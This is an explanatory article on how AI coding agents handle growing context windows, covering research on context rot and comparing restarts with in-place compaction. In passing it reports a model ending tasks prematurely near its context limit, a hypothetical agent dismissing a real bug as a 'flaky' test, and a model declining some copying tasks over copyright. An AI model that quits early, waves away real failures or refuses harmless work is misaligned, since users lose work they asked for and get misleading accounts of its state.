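# Restarting an AI agent with a clean context versus compacting its context in place

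## Agents, context windows and the two ways to renew a context

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools, reading files and running commands until it has an answer. The contents of each file and the output of each command are added to the text that the model must take in at the next step. A model can take in only so much at once, and on a long task the text outgrows that limit, so the software that runs the agent has to cut it down. It can end the run and start a new agent with a clean context, and the new agent reads files to find out how far the work has got. Or it can replace the old conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction, and let the same session continue. Both methods discard most of what the agent has read, but they keep different information, which can include the agent's mistakes about the task.

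### Three steps of a coding agent

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The context is the text the model receives at a particular step. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. This limit includes the model's reply, as Bolin notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

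A model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "open this file", and an ordinary program called the harness carries it out. The harness appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle, which developers call the agent loop, repeats until the model writes a reply without a tool call. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness of Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven, has roughly 100 lines of code, while the largest commercial harnesses have about a million.

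A developer might ask a coding agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`, a file that handles logins. This example comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The token counts below come from another Anthropic page, *Explore the context window*, which simulates a similar repair. They leave out the few words it takes to ask for a file or a command.

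| Step | What the model asks for | What joins the context | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | standing instructions, project notes, tool names (7,850); the user's request (45) | 7,895 |
| 1 | run the tests | test output with three failures (1,200) | 9,095 |
| 2 | open `auth.ts` and its test file | both files (2,400 and 1,600) | 13,095 |
| 3 | edit `auth.ts`, run the tests again | the edit (400), new test output (1,200) | 14,695 |

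A fourth call then produces the closing message to the user. It still includes everything from the earlier calls, even the test output from step 1, which step 3 made obsolete, and every line of both files as they were before the edit. Over the four calls, the harness sends 44,780 tokens, of which 14,695 are distinct text. Providers cache the repeated opening of each request, which makes rereading it cheap, but cached text takes up as much of the context window as uncached text.

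### The model keeps nothing between calls

The harness resends everything with each request because language models are stateless. As Valente explains in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), they retain nothing from earlier exchanges, so the agent must rebuild the context every time. If the harness leaves something out, the model responds without that information.

Valente's own teaching agent, Ark, shows how much this lets a harness leave out. Ark's loop is 18 lines long, and to save tokens it sends the model only the four most recent steps, along with a short automatic list of the files read, the searches made and whether the tests have run. The contents of a file opened in the first step are therefore gone by the sixth request, though the model can still see from the list that it read the file.

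An agent's "memory" is text that the harness puts into the context, or files that the agent can open with a tool. Claude Code has both kinds. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, every new session loads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that people write, and the beginning of a file of notes that the agent saved earlier. A "clean" context is therefore rarely empty, and some of what it starts with may be an earlier agent's opinion.

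An agent's memory is usually readable text, but there are exceptions. When Codex compacts a conversation, OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item that users cannot inspect. Bolin says it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compresses earlier material into "soft tokens", vectors that stand in for text inside the model. In both cases the harness still has to pass the material back at the next call, but it is harder for anyone to check what it contains.

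A session is the continuing record that a harness keeps of one piece of work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a service for running long tasks, defines it as an append-only log of everything that happened, stored outside the context window. The harness selects what the model will see from this log. An instance is one run of a model from a clean context until the harness discards that context. A session can span many contexts, but whether it can also contain many instances depends on whether compaction counts as discarding the context.

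### Why long tasks outgrow the window

Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, writes the growth of the context as a sum. If C₀ is the starting context, oⱼ the model's output at step j and rⱼ the tool result that follows it, then the context at step t is

Cₜ = C₀ + Σ (oⱼ + rⱼ), summed over all steps j before t.

With round numbers the consequence is easy to see. In Anthropic's simulation, an agent that has fixed one bug, added a test and reported back already holds just under 20,000 tokens. Suppose it goes on from there and every further step adds 2,000:

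20,000 + 80 × 2,000 = 180,000 tokens after 80 steps.

Many models have a window of 200,000 tokens, so ten more steps would fill it and leave no room for a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million-token window for recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2. At the same rate, that window lasts 490 steps. Once the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's servers reject the request with an error.

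For ordinary repairs, 2,000 tokens a step is too high an estimate. Kumar measured 600 published runs of coding agents, covering two models and two harnesses, and found median tool results of only 118 to 286 tokens and median run lengths of 60 to 134 steps. A few very large results raise the mean, but Kumar's breakdown by type of step still implies a mean of only about 450 tokens per result. At that rate, tool results alone would take about 350 steps to add 160,000 tokens, and most single bug fixes of this kind would end long before then.

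Other factors push the figure up. Kumar's reconstruction does not carry the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, whereas for Anthropic's recent models, the company's servers by default keep that reasoning in the context, where it counts toward the window. The context also grows unevenly. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) follows one repair in the astronomy library Astropy step by step and shows that the steps with heavy input are those where the agent opens new files or runs tests. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* breaks down the contexts of agents in real use, on models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that tool results took the largest share and kept growing as the work went on. This is compatible with Kumar's small medians, since many small results add up to a long context.

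The 80-step example fits an agent that reads a lot at each step. An agent that reads less takes more steps to fill its context window, but agents that build a whole application over several hours do fill it. They also run into problems well before the window is full, because models become less reliable as their input grows.

### Restart and compaction

A renewal happens whenever the harness replaces the old context. Each renewal requires choosing what to keep before anyone knows what the later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls such choices irreversible and says the discarded messages can be recovered only if they were stored. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post on agents that build complete web applications distinguishes the two kinds of renewal.

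The first is the restart, or context reset in the post's terms. The harness clears the context and starts a fresh agent, which receives a structured handoff with the state of the work and the next steps. The handoff is usually a file, such as a plan or a progress log. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company on the difficulty that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." If the handoff file leaves something out, the new agent has to work it out again from the code or do without it. Restarting also makes the harness more complicated and uses extra tokens and time on each run. Some developers automate restarts with a script that keeps launching new agents on the same prompt. The best-known example is Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph" loop of July 2025.

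The second is compaction. The harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from the shortened history. In the simulated session, 14,375 tokens of conversation shrink to a summary of about 1,700 (the simulation assumes a ratio of 12%), while most of the standing instructions reload in full. The user sees one continuous session and needs no handoff file, but the agent doesn't get a clean slate. This mattered for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work too early when it seemed to be near its context limit, a habit the company calls "context anxiety". Restarts fixed the problem, which compaction alone had not done. The habit had largely gone in the next model Anthropic tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and the company dropped the restarts and used compaction to manage the growing context.

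Anthropic's descriptions of compaction differ on how distinct it is from a restart. In the March 2026 post, "the same agent" continues after compaction. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, describes compaction as starting a new context window with the summary in it. The earlier description fits the mechanics well. After either a restart or compaction, a stateless model receives a new, shorter text and retains nothing else from the old run. The project files, including all the agent's edits, are also the same in both cases.

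The remaining difference is in the text the model receives. After compaction, it receives a summary of the whole conversation as its own past, typically one it wrote itself with that conversation in view. After a restart, it receives the original task and whatever the handoff file contains, and has to inspect the project itself. A handoff file could be so thorough that it amounts to a summary, and a summary could be so thin that the agent has to start over. Real systems fall at various points in between, so restarting and compacting are not sharply distinct.

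### Getting work done, and carrying a view of the task

The two designs can be compared by how many tasks an agent finishes with each, and how many tokens and how much time it uses. Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 suggests that which design does better can change from one model to the next.

An agent can also act on a mistaken belief about its task. Suppose the agent repairing the login code runs the tests early on and one fails. When it runs them again, that test passes, so the agent concludes that the test is "flaky", meaning that it passes or fails at random, and ignores the failure from then on. But the test fails whenever two login tokens expire in the same second, because of a real bug. The agent may work competently for another hundred steps without investigating the bug, because each new failure looks like the one it has already explained.

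The belief about the flaky test is part of the agent's framing, its working view of what the goal is, what it can assume and which approach it has chosen. Every agent needs a framing, and most of it is usually right, but it can remain after the evidence for it is gone. A summary might keep the line "all tests pass except one flaky one" but drop the two test runs it was based on. After a restart, a new instance that runs the tests sees a failure that isn't labeled flaky, and might investigate. But if the progress log includes the label, or if the old instance marked the test to be skipped in the code, the restart hasn't removed much of the old framing.

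Framing persistence is the extent to which an earlier instance's framing still shapes the work after one or more renewals. The second question is which design produces more of it. Persistence can be useful, because if the test really had been flaky, a new instance without that label would have spent its first steps investigating a meaningless failure. The design that finishes more tasks might do so because it preserves sound conclusions, but it might also preserve unsound ones in the same way.

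## How models get worse as their input grows

Developers call the loss of reliability on long inputs "context rot", and it is the main reason to restart or compact a context that still has room. The term covers at least three effects. Adding text may make a model less reliable, whatever the text contains. The model may overlook a passage in the middle of its input that it would have used at the start. Passages that resemble the answer may also distract it.

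A working agent faces the effects of length, position and distraction together. In the login repair, every step makes the context longer, moves the user's request further from the end and adds text that looks like what the agent needs, such as test output from before the last edit. An experiment has to vary these one at a time. To test length, it must add only irrelevant filler and keep the question, the evidence and the evidence's position fixed. To test position, it must move the evidence without changing any of the text. To test distraction, it must replace neutral filler with text that resembles the answer, keeping length and position fixed. The task must also stay equally hard, which is difficult to arrange because longer documents tend to come with harder questions.

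Early attention went to where information appears in the input. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input than when it was at the start or end, and developers began to put important material at either end. Newer results are mixed. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. According to hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Kelly Hong of the software company Chroma, Hong did not see this pattern in the company's tests. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

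### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Much of the discussion of context rot goes back to Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025). Chroma makes a vector database, which developers use to find the passages relevant to a query so they can send a model only those instead of a whole archive. The company therefore benefits if models seem to handle long inputs poorly, as The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* points out. But Chroma has published the code for its tests, so anyone can rerun them.

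Most of the experiments build on a task called "needle in a haystack", in which the experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asks the model about it. Chroma kept the question and the needle the same while testing eight lengths of surrounding text and 11 needle positions. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, and made 194,480 model calls for the needle tests.

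The standard needle-in-a-haystack task is easy because the question repeats the needle's words. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two haystacks, one of essays and one of research papers, and scored how close each needle was in meaning to its question, with 1 as the closest match. The scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers. The stronger models did well on short inputs even with the loosest matches, so the pairs themselves can't have been too hard. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the loose matches than for the close ones. The loose matches are more like what an agent faces when it searches its own history, because it seldom knows the exact wording of what it needs.

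In Chroma's distractor test, the needle was a tip from a college classmate to write every week. Chroma added up to four distractors, sentences that nearly answered the question, such as a tip from a college professor or one from the classmate that the narrator no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. Some distractors did more harm than others, and this gap widened as the input grew. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one.

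Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the haystack, which left its length and topic unchanged. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text than on coherent essays and papers. Chroma has no explanation for this, but the result shows that performance depends on more than token count.

In the last test, models had to copy a run of identical words with one odd word in it, such as "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". The runs had between 25 and 10,000 words, and Chroma tried 1,090 combinations of run length and odd-word position for each of seven word pairs. Every model got worse as the runs grew. Gemini models began to write words that were not in the input, typically once the runs reached around 500 to 750 words. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the attempts, in some cases citing copyright. Since the output had to grow along with the input, the decline could come from trouble reading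 a long text, trouble writing one, or both.

In the comparison closest to an agent's session, Chroma asked the models each of 306 questions about chat histories twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the position of the relevant parts and the amount of distracting text also change, and only the long version requires the model to search.

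### Losses with the evidence in hand

A model might do worse on long inputs simply because it fails to find the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question that followed it. The problems were math word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), small programming tasks, and sums of three variables from a list of 50. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

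Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly with 30,000 tokens of essays in between, but its accuracy on those problems still fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The paper's headline range, losses of 13.9% to 85%, is in percentage points. The lower figure matches the loss of another small model, Mistral-7B, on multiple choice at 7,500 tokens, and the upper figure matches Llama's fall from 96% to 11% on the sums at 30,000 tokens. The range omits some smaller losses, such as Llama's 12.3 points on the math problems. Retrieval was also imperfect in the worst case, with exact recitation down 17 points.

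To remove distraction, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space. They also tried moving the evidence next to the question, and finally masked the filler, so that the model could not attend to it at all but the evidence stayed as far from the question as before. Llama's losses at 30,000 tokens, in points, were:

| Filler | Sums | Math problems | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 |
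| Blank space between them | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 |
| Blank space before both | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 |
| Masked filler between them | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 |

The kind of filler hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, as we would expect if only input length mattered, but it made a large difference on the arithmetic problems. The distance between the evidence and the question also made a large difference on those problems.

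*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) disputes that conclusion. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. A model with 1.5 billion parameters still got 96% to 99% right at the full length. When Liu masked the same filler, as Du and colleagues had, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Masking leaves a long gap between positions that doesn't occur in training, so the gap may have caused the loss. On multiple-choice questions, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text lowered it by less than two points.

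This weakens two of the controls in the earlier paper, but it doesn't explain the drop with plain essays, which were neither masked nor blank. Liu tested neutral text on multiple choice only up to 4,096 tokens, and the retrieval results come from models of at most 3 billion parameters. Length by itself therefore seems to do little harm when a model looks up a fact, but it may still make models much worse at reasoning from that fact, at least small ones.

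Liu also found that filler made of similar sentences cut accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of the harm came from sentences that gave the river a different code. On inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, sentences about the codes of other things did little harm, and accuracy stayed at 97% or more when nothing contradicted the river's code. A model that reads two codes for the river can't tell which one the experimenter meant, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from the question having no definite answer. Chroma's distractors are better evidence of real confusion, because a careful reader can rule them out.

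An agent's context falls between these cases. It often contains several versions of the same fact, such as a test that failed and later passed, and their order shows which is current. Liu cites earlier experiments in which a value changed repeatedly and the model had to report the latest one. Accuracy fell toward zero as the number of updates increased.

### How far the effect has shrunk

The closed models that Du and colleagues tested lost less accuracy than the small open ones. With 30,000 tokens of blank space in its input, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the math problems, 1 on multiple choice and none on the sums. Since then, the clearest progress has been in retrieval. In a test called MRCR, the model must find a particular request, such as the third, among several nearly identical ones in a long conversation, so the test measures the effects of distraction and length together. The scores below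 are for the version with eight such requests. The first three come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, and the last two from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (at 1 million) |
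| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

The error rate of OpenAI's models at the longest inputs fell from 63% to under 4% in about six months. The programmer Simon Willison said OpenAI may have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it is harder to tell how general the progress is.

A small effect of length remains on questions that need reasoning. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions about natural documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Within a task, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of document length was associated with a loss of 1.66 points. The same change in percentile for the number of dependent reasoning steps was associated with a loss of 1.60 points. The loss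 associated with length was 2.01 points when the evidence was widely scattered and 1.13 when it was close together. The paper calls this difference sharp, though it is under one point. These results are correlations, because the study compares different questions rather than the same question at several lengths.

A model can fail a hard task at any context length, so failure with a long context is not always due to the length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several simple tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, but their scores collapsed when the tasks became harder. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on repairing web applications and found that success kept falling as more repairs depended on one another, even after the contexts had stopped growing much. Among runs on the same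 task, those with longer contexts did very slightly better.

Agents still perform worse as context accumulates during a run. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models, including GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5-397B, on research questions that take many web searches. The models often stopped with no answer, or with an uncertain wrong one, long before filling their context windows of 200,000 tokens or more. Such endings were more common in runs with more failed attempts than in others of similar length, and in longer runs than in shorter ones with a similar share of failed attempts. Telling the agent to keep searching hardly helped. With GLM-4.7 on the hardest benchmark, the rate of such endings fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

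### Attention, training and less checking

The most common explanation is that attention spreads too thin. Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model gives every token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has score s and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the share of the evidence is

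a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ)), summed over all other tokens j.

Suppose the evidence contributes exp(s) = 1 and each irrelevant token contributes 1/20,000. Then the evidence gets 95% of the attention when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, and half when there are 20,000. A single distracting token that scores as high as the evidence also takes half. So the formula allows for both a length effect and a distraction effect, and the distraction effect needs far less text.

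Liu measured this share in five small models over 126,473 trials. It accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance the models lost, while input length accounted for 2% to 8%. In one model, the losses stayed near zero until the share had dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Liu did not manipulate attention, so the link may not be causal. In contexts without a contradiction, where losses were milder, the share explained at most 10% of the variation, so those losses remain largely unexplained.

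The second possible cause is that training includes too few examples in which related passages are very far apart, so the model handles long distances badly. Du and colleagues connect their results to earlier work on this idea. Liu's masking result also fits, since an unfamiliar gap hurt performance where the same stretch of readable text did not. If training is the cause, better training should shrink the effect, which is consistent with the improved MRCR scores. However, OpenAI hasn't explained the improvement, and a change in architecture could also have produced it.

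A third explanation is that models that reason at length before they answer do less of that reasoning when the input is long. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad math problems. Qwen3.5-27B then wrote 43% less reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Most of the missing text was the checking that normally follows a first answer. To test whether the long context caused this, they took nearly finished chains of reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in front.

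This is the best causal evidence of the three, because the reasoning up to that point was identical and only the context differed. Less checking doesn't always hurt, though. On a set of science questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less reasoning when another problem came before the question in the conversation, but its score fell by less than one point. The plays lowered accuracy mostly on medium and hard problems.

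### Renewing early

These results favor renewing a context well before the window is full. Some developers already do this. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. The paper supports early compaction partly by citing the loss of up to 85% that Du and colleagues found, but that figure comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Tests with agents are a better guide. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a long planning simulation scored by how much money an agent ends up with, GPT-5.4 did best when the harness kept the last 20 turns of the conversation, and three other models did best with 30. All four did worse when the harness kept more turns than that, but each setting was run only three times.

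The evidence that models get worse as their input grows doesn't favor restarting over compacting, since a handoff file and a summary both give the next step a short input. Xia and colleagues tried seven ways of shortening the context, and all of them raised average accuracy for both models in the comparison. Summarizing the history when it reached a set length raised Qwen3.5 from 54.4% to 59.3% and GLM-4.7 from 51.8% to 60.4%. Discarding all tool results except the latest, with no summary, gave 60.3% and 59.5%. Part of the gain came from agents searching for longer when their contexts were shorter.

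Shortening the context can also make an agent less reliable. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini, chains of dependent operations such as updates to account balances. When the harness kept only a brief record of the current state and the most recent turns, success fell faster as the number of steps grew than it did with the full history. The tasks were artificial, but the risk applies to any restart or compaction that drops something later steps depend on.

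Restarting or compacting can also keep too much. Models tend to rely on wrong assumptions from earlier in a conversation, and they may use an outdated line in a summary or handoff file instead of the current facts, even when the context is short.

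## How in-place compaction works

Compaction happens between steps of the agent loop, usually because the context is running out of room. Products differ in when they compact, what they keep besides the summary, and whether anyone can read the result.

### One compaction, step by step

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, write the history after t steps as

hₜ = (s, u, z₁, …, zₜ), with each zᵢ = (aᵢ, oᵢ).

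Here s is the system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions, and u is the user's task. Each z pairs one reply from the model, a, with the tool result that followed it, o. Compaction keeps or drops these pairs whole, so it never separates a tool call from its result. C is the context budget, |hₜ| is the length of the history in tokens, and T_comp is a reserve. Compaction starts when

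C − |hₜ| < T_comp.

Li, Hou and colleagues gave their agents budgets of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens and held 10,240 of those in reserve, so compaction started at about 84% or 87% of the budget. They limited each reply to the same number of tokens as the reserve, so the reserve is roughly the room the model needs to write one long summary.

In pseudocode, with q_sum as the instruction to summarize:

```
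h = s + u
loop:
    a = model(h)                      # reply, usually with a tool call
    if a has no tool call: return a
    o = run the tool call
    h = h + (a, o)                    # one complete step
    if C - |h| < T_comp:              # too little room left
        S = model(h + q_sum)          # the model writes a summary
        h = s + u + S + last k steps  # the rebuilt context
```

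The loop then resumes, and the model's next call receives the new h. The last k steps stay word for word because they show the exact current state of the work, such as the latest test output. Li, Hou and colleagues keep two steps, or fewer if two don't fit.

The pseudocode also keeps the user's task word for word, as Jiang, Brbic and Moor do in *RECAP* (2026). The formula in *CompactionRL* has no separate place for it. There the rebuilt context consists of the system prompt, the summary in a fixed template and the last steps, and q_sum asks the model to restate the original goal. An agent that has misread its task could therefore lose the user's wording and keep its own misreading. (Both papers go on to train models to write better summaries.)

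Take the agent from the earlier example, which holds 20,000 tokens after its first repair and reaches 180,000 after 80 more steps of 2,000 tokens each. With a budget of 200,000 and a reserve of 20,000, the next step sets off compaction. If the standing instructions and the request take 7,895 tokens, the summary takes 3,000 and the harness keeps two steps, the new context has

7,895 + 3,000 + 2 × 2,000 = 14,895 tokens,

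and the agent can take another 83 steps before the next compaction.

Real contexts grow less evenly, and a single step can push one far past the trigger. In He's *Context engineering* (2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, an agent read eight long documents about aging research, with compaction set to start at 180,000 tokens. Its context held 169,164 tokens when it opened four more documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The model then had to summarize more than 330,000 tokens, which it reduced to 2,783. The tutorial lists the run's peak as 169,164 tokens, which excludes the summarizing call. The run worked because the model had a million-token window. With a 200,000-token window, the summary request itself would not have fit. OpenAI warns developers that a conversation they send for compaction must still fit in the model's window.

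Token counts can also be wrong. A common rule of thumb is four characters per token. One of the documents has 27,465 tokens by that rule, according to He's log, but 41,260 by Anthropic's own counter. A harness that relied on the rule could start compacting too late.

### What the model writes

*RECAP* prints its full prompt. The harness appends it to the conversation, so the model reads it with the whole history still in view. The prompt tells the model that the task is paused and that it should write a "handoff summary" covering:

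- how far the work has got, and the key decisions
- context, constraints and observations that matter
- the next steps
- any data, examples or references that the later work depends on.

The model must reply concisely without calling any tools, and its entire reply becomes the summary. The harness then deletes the older steps. Jiang and colleagues keep only the most recent step (k = 1), so the rebuilt context consists of the original task, the summary and that step. The prompt refers to the summary's reader as "another agent", although the same model continues the task.

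Other prompts ask for much the same. The default prompt in Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page of developer documentation from May 2026, is a short paragraph asking for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Custom instructions replace this default entirely, so instructions that mention only code snippets don't ask for next steps.

None of these prompts calls for the evidence behind a decision, such as the two test runs behind the "flaky" label in the login repair, but developers can ask for more. For the aging research, He suggests telling the model to keep every lifespan figure and effect size, along with the organism it came from.

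The model that does the work usually writes the summary too, but another model can. *Managing Context & Compaction*, a guide to the software company Docker's coding agent, notes that the summary is the most expensive call in a session, because it runs when the context is largest, and recommends giving the job to a smaller model. Li, Hou and colleagues found some evidence against this recommendation when they kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and changed only the summarizer, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects.

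| Summarizer | Tasks solved | Summaries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (the agent itself) | 50.5% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% | 1.13 |

The sample had 200 tasks, so the five-point gap between the top two rows is only ten tasks. Still, the agent needed only about one summary per run, and a single poor summary could plausibly make it fail a task.

### Clearing, trimming and native compaction

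Summarizing is one of several ways to shorten a context in place. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, offers four. The institute's *Compaction* describes them and their default settings.

| Form | What the harness removes | What remains | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | the conversation | system messages, the original input, a summary | yes |
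| Edit | older reasoning, and all but the last three tool results | everything else, including the old tool calls | yes |
| Trim | the oldest 20% of messages | system messages, the original input, the newest 80% | yes |
| Native | depends on the provider | depends on the provider | Anthropic's yes, OpenAI's no |

Editing and trimming need no extra call to the model. Editing can also free a lot of space, because tool results take up so much of the context. In He's run of the research agent without any compaction, file contents made up 96% of the final context. In a smaller demonstration, clearing two of three documents shrank a conversation from 128,740 to 43,060 tokens. The conversation still showed which files the model had opened, and the model could open them again.

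Rerunning a test doesn't recover its deleted output, because the new run produces a new result. Editing also leaves the model's own remarks in place. In the login repair, it would delete the output of the two test runs but keep the model's remark that the test was flaky. The context would then contain the conclusion without its evidence, even though nobody wrote a summary.

UK AISI recommends editing and trimming the context for short and medium tasks and native compaction for other tasks, with summarization as the fallback when a provider doesn't offer native compaction. Native compaction runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic returns a plain-text summary. OpenAI returns an encrypted item, as in Codex, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* also shows an encrypted result. A developer can read Anthropic's summary to check whether it kept a particular detail, such as a note about a flaky test.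 Docker's agent also has a command that displays its latest summary in full. Developers can't read an encrypted item, so they can only infer what it kept from what the agent does next.

The encrypted item may replace only part of the conversation. A passage of OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, says that all earlier user messages stay word for word and that the item replaces the model's replies, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. OpenAI's current page says only that the output can include retained items. If user messages do stay, the agent can still reread what the user asked for.

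Long tasks need more than one compaction. In *RECAP*, the second summary covers the first summary and everything after it, and the harness then drops the first. Codex also keeps only the newest summary, according to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026). With this approach, the agent keeps a fact from the start of the work only if every summary includes it. Inspect instead looks for an existing summary and summarizes only what came after it.

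A harness can keep the full history outside the context. Inspect, for example, keeps every message and changes only what the model receives, so a researcher can later compare the summary with the original. The agent can't make this comparison unless the harness gives it a tool to do so. If the agent has Inspect's memory tool, the harness can also warn it shortly before compaction so that it can save important points to files, which makes compaction more like a restart.

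### When to compact

Many harnesses don't compact the context until the window is nearly full. Inspect and Docker's agent both start compacting at 90% by default. In October 2025, OpenAI engineer aibrahim-oai proposed the same threshold for Codex because users were running into the context limit and usually didn't know what to do. Codex users can set a lower threshold, but Vaughan reports that Codex ignores any setting above 90%.

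This rule prevents errors but does little about context degradation, because 90% of a million-token window is 900,000 tokens. Anthropic's automatic compaction starts at a fixed 150,000 tokens by default, which is 75% of a 200,000-token window but 15% of a million-token one. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, compacts at half the window, according to the company's *context compression and caching*.

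Other harnesses compact at regular intervals, such as after a set number of tokens or turns. This is similar to using a threshold. A harness that compacts whenever the context reaches 30% of the window also does so at roughly regular intervals, because the context has to grow back each time. In both cases the timing depends only on length, and compaction may interrupt the agent in the middle of a calculation.

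A developer who knows the task can pick better moments to compact. One guide from Anthropic describes an agent that works through support tickets and compacts after every few tickets, when it has little unfinished work to lose. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends compaction on demand over the automatic threshold. The developer's program determines when to request a summary, and it can do so in the background while the agent keeps working, then swap the summary in when it arrives.

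The agent can also decide for itself when to replace its context. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experimental mode of Codex that shows the model how much of its token budget is left and gives it a tool to open a fresh context. The fresh context contains no summary, so this mode is closer to a restart than to compaction.

### Letting the agent decide

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents can time compaction well without extra training. Their system, SelfCompact, stops the agent at regular intervals and asks whether to compress or continue. It also gives the model a rubric, a short list of conditions to check by quoting evidence from its own work. The model should compress when it has settled part of the problem or is nearing an answer, and continue when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck.

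If the model answers "continue", the harness deletes the check question and the answer, and the work continues as before. If it answers "compress", the same model writes a summary, and the new context contains only the original question and that summary. The check takes little compute because the harness adds it to the end of the conversation, and the provider has already cached everything before it.

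The instruction to continue when stuck is debatable, because an agent may be stuck due to a mistaken assumption in its context and might do better with less of that context. The study doesn't test this condition separately.

Three open models answered research questions that need many web searches, 150 from each of three benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, with the cost per question in brackets.

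| Model | No compaction | Summary at 30% of the window | Discard everything at 30% | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 38.2% ($0.03) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
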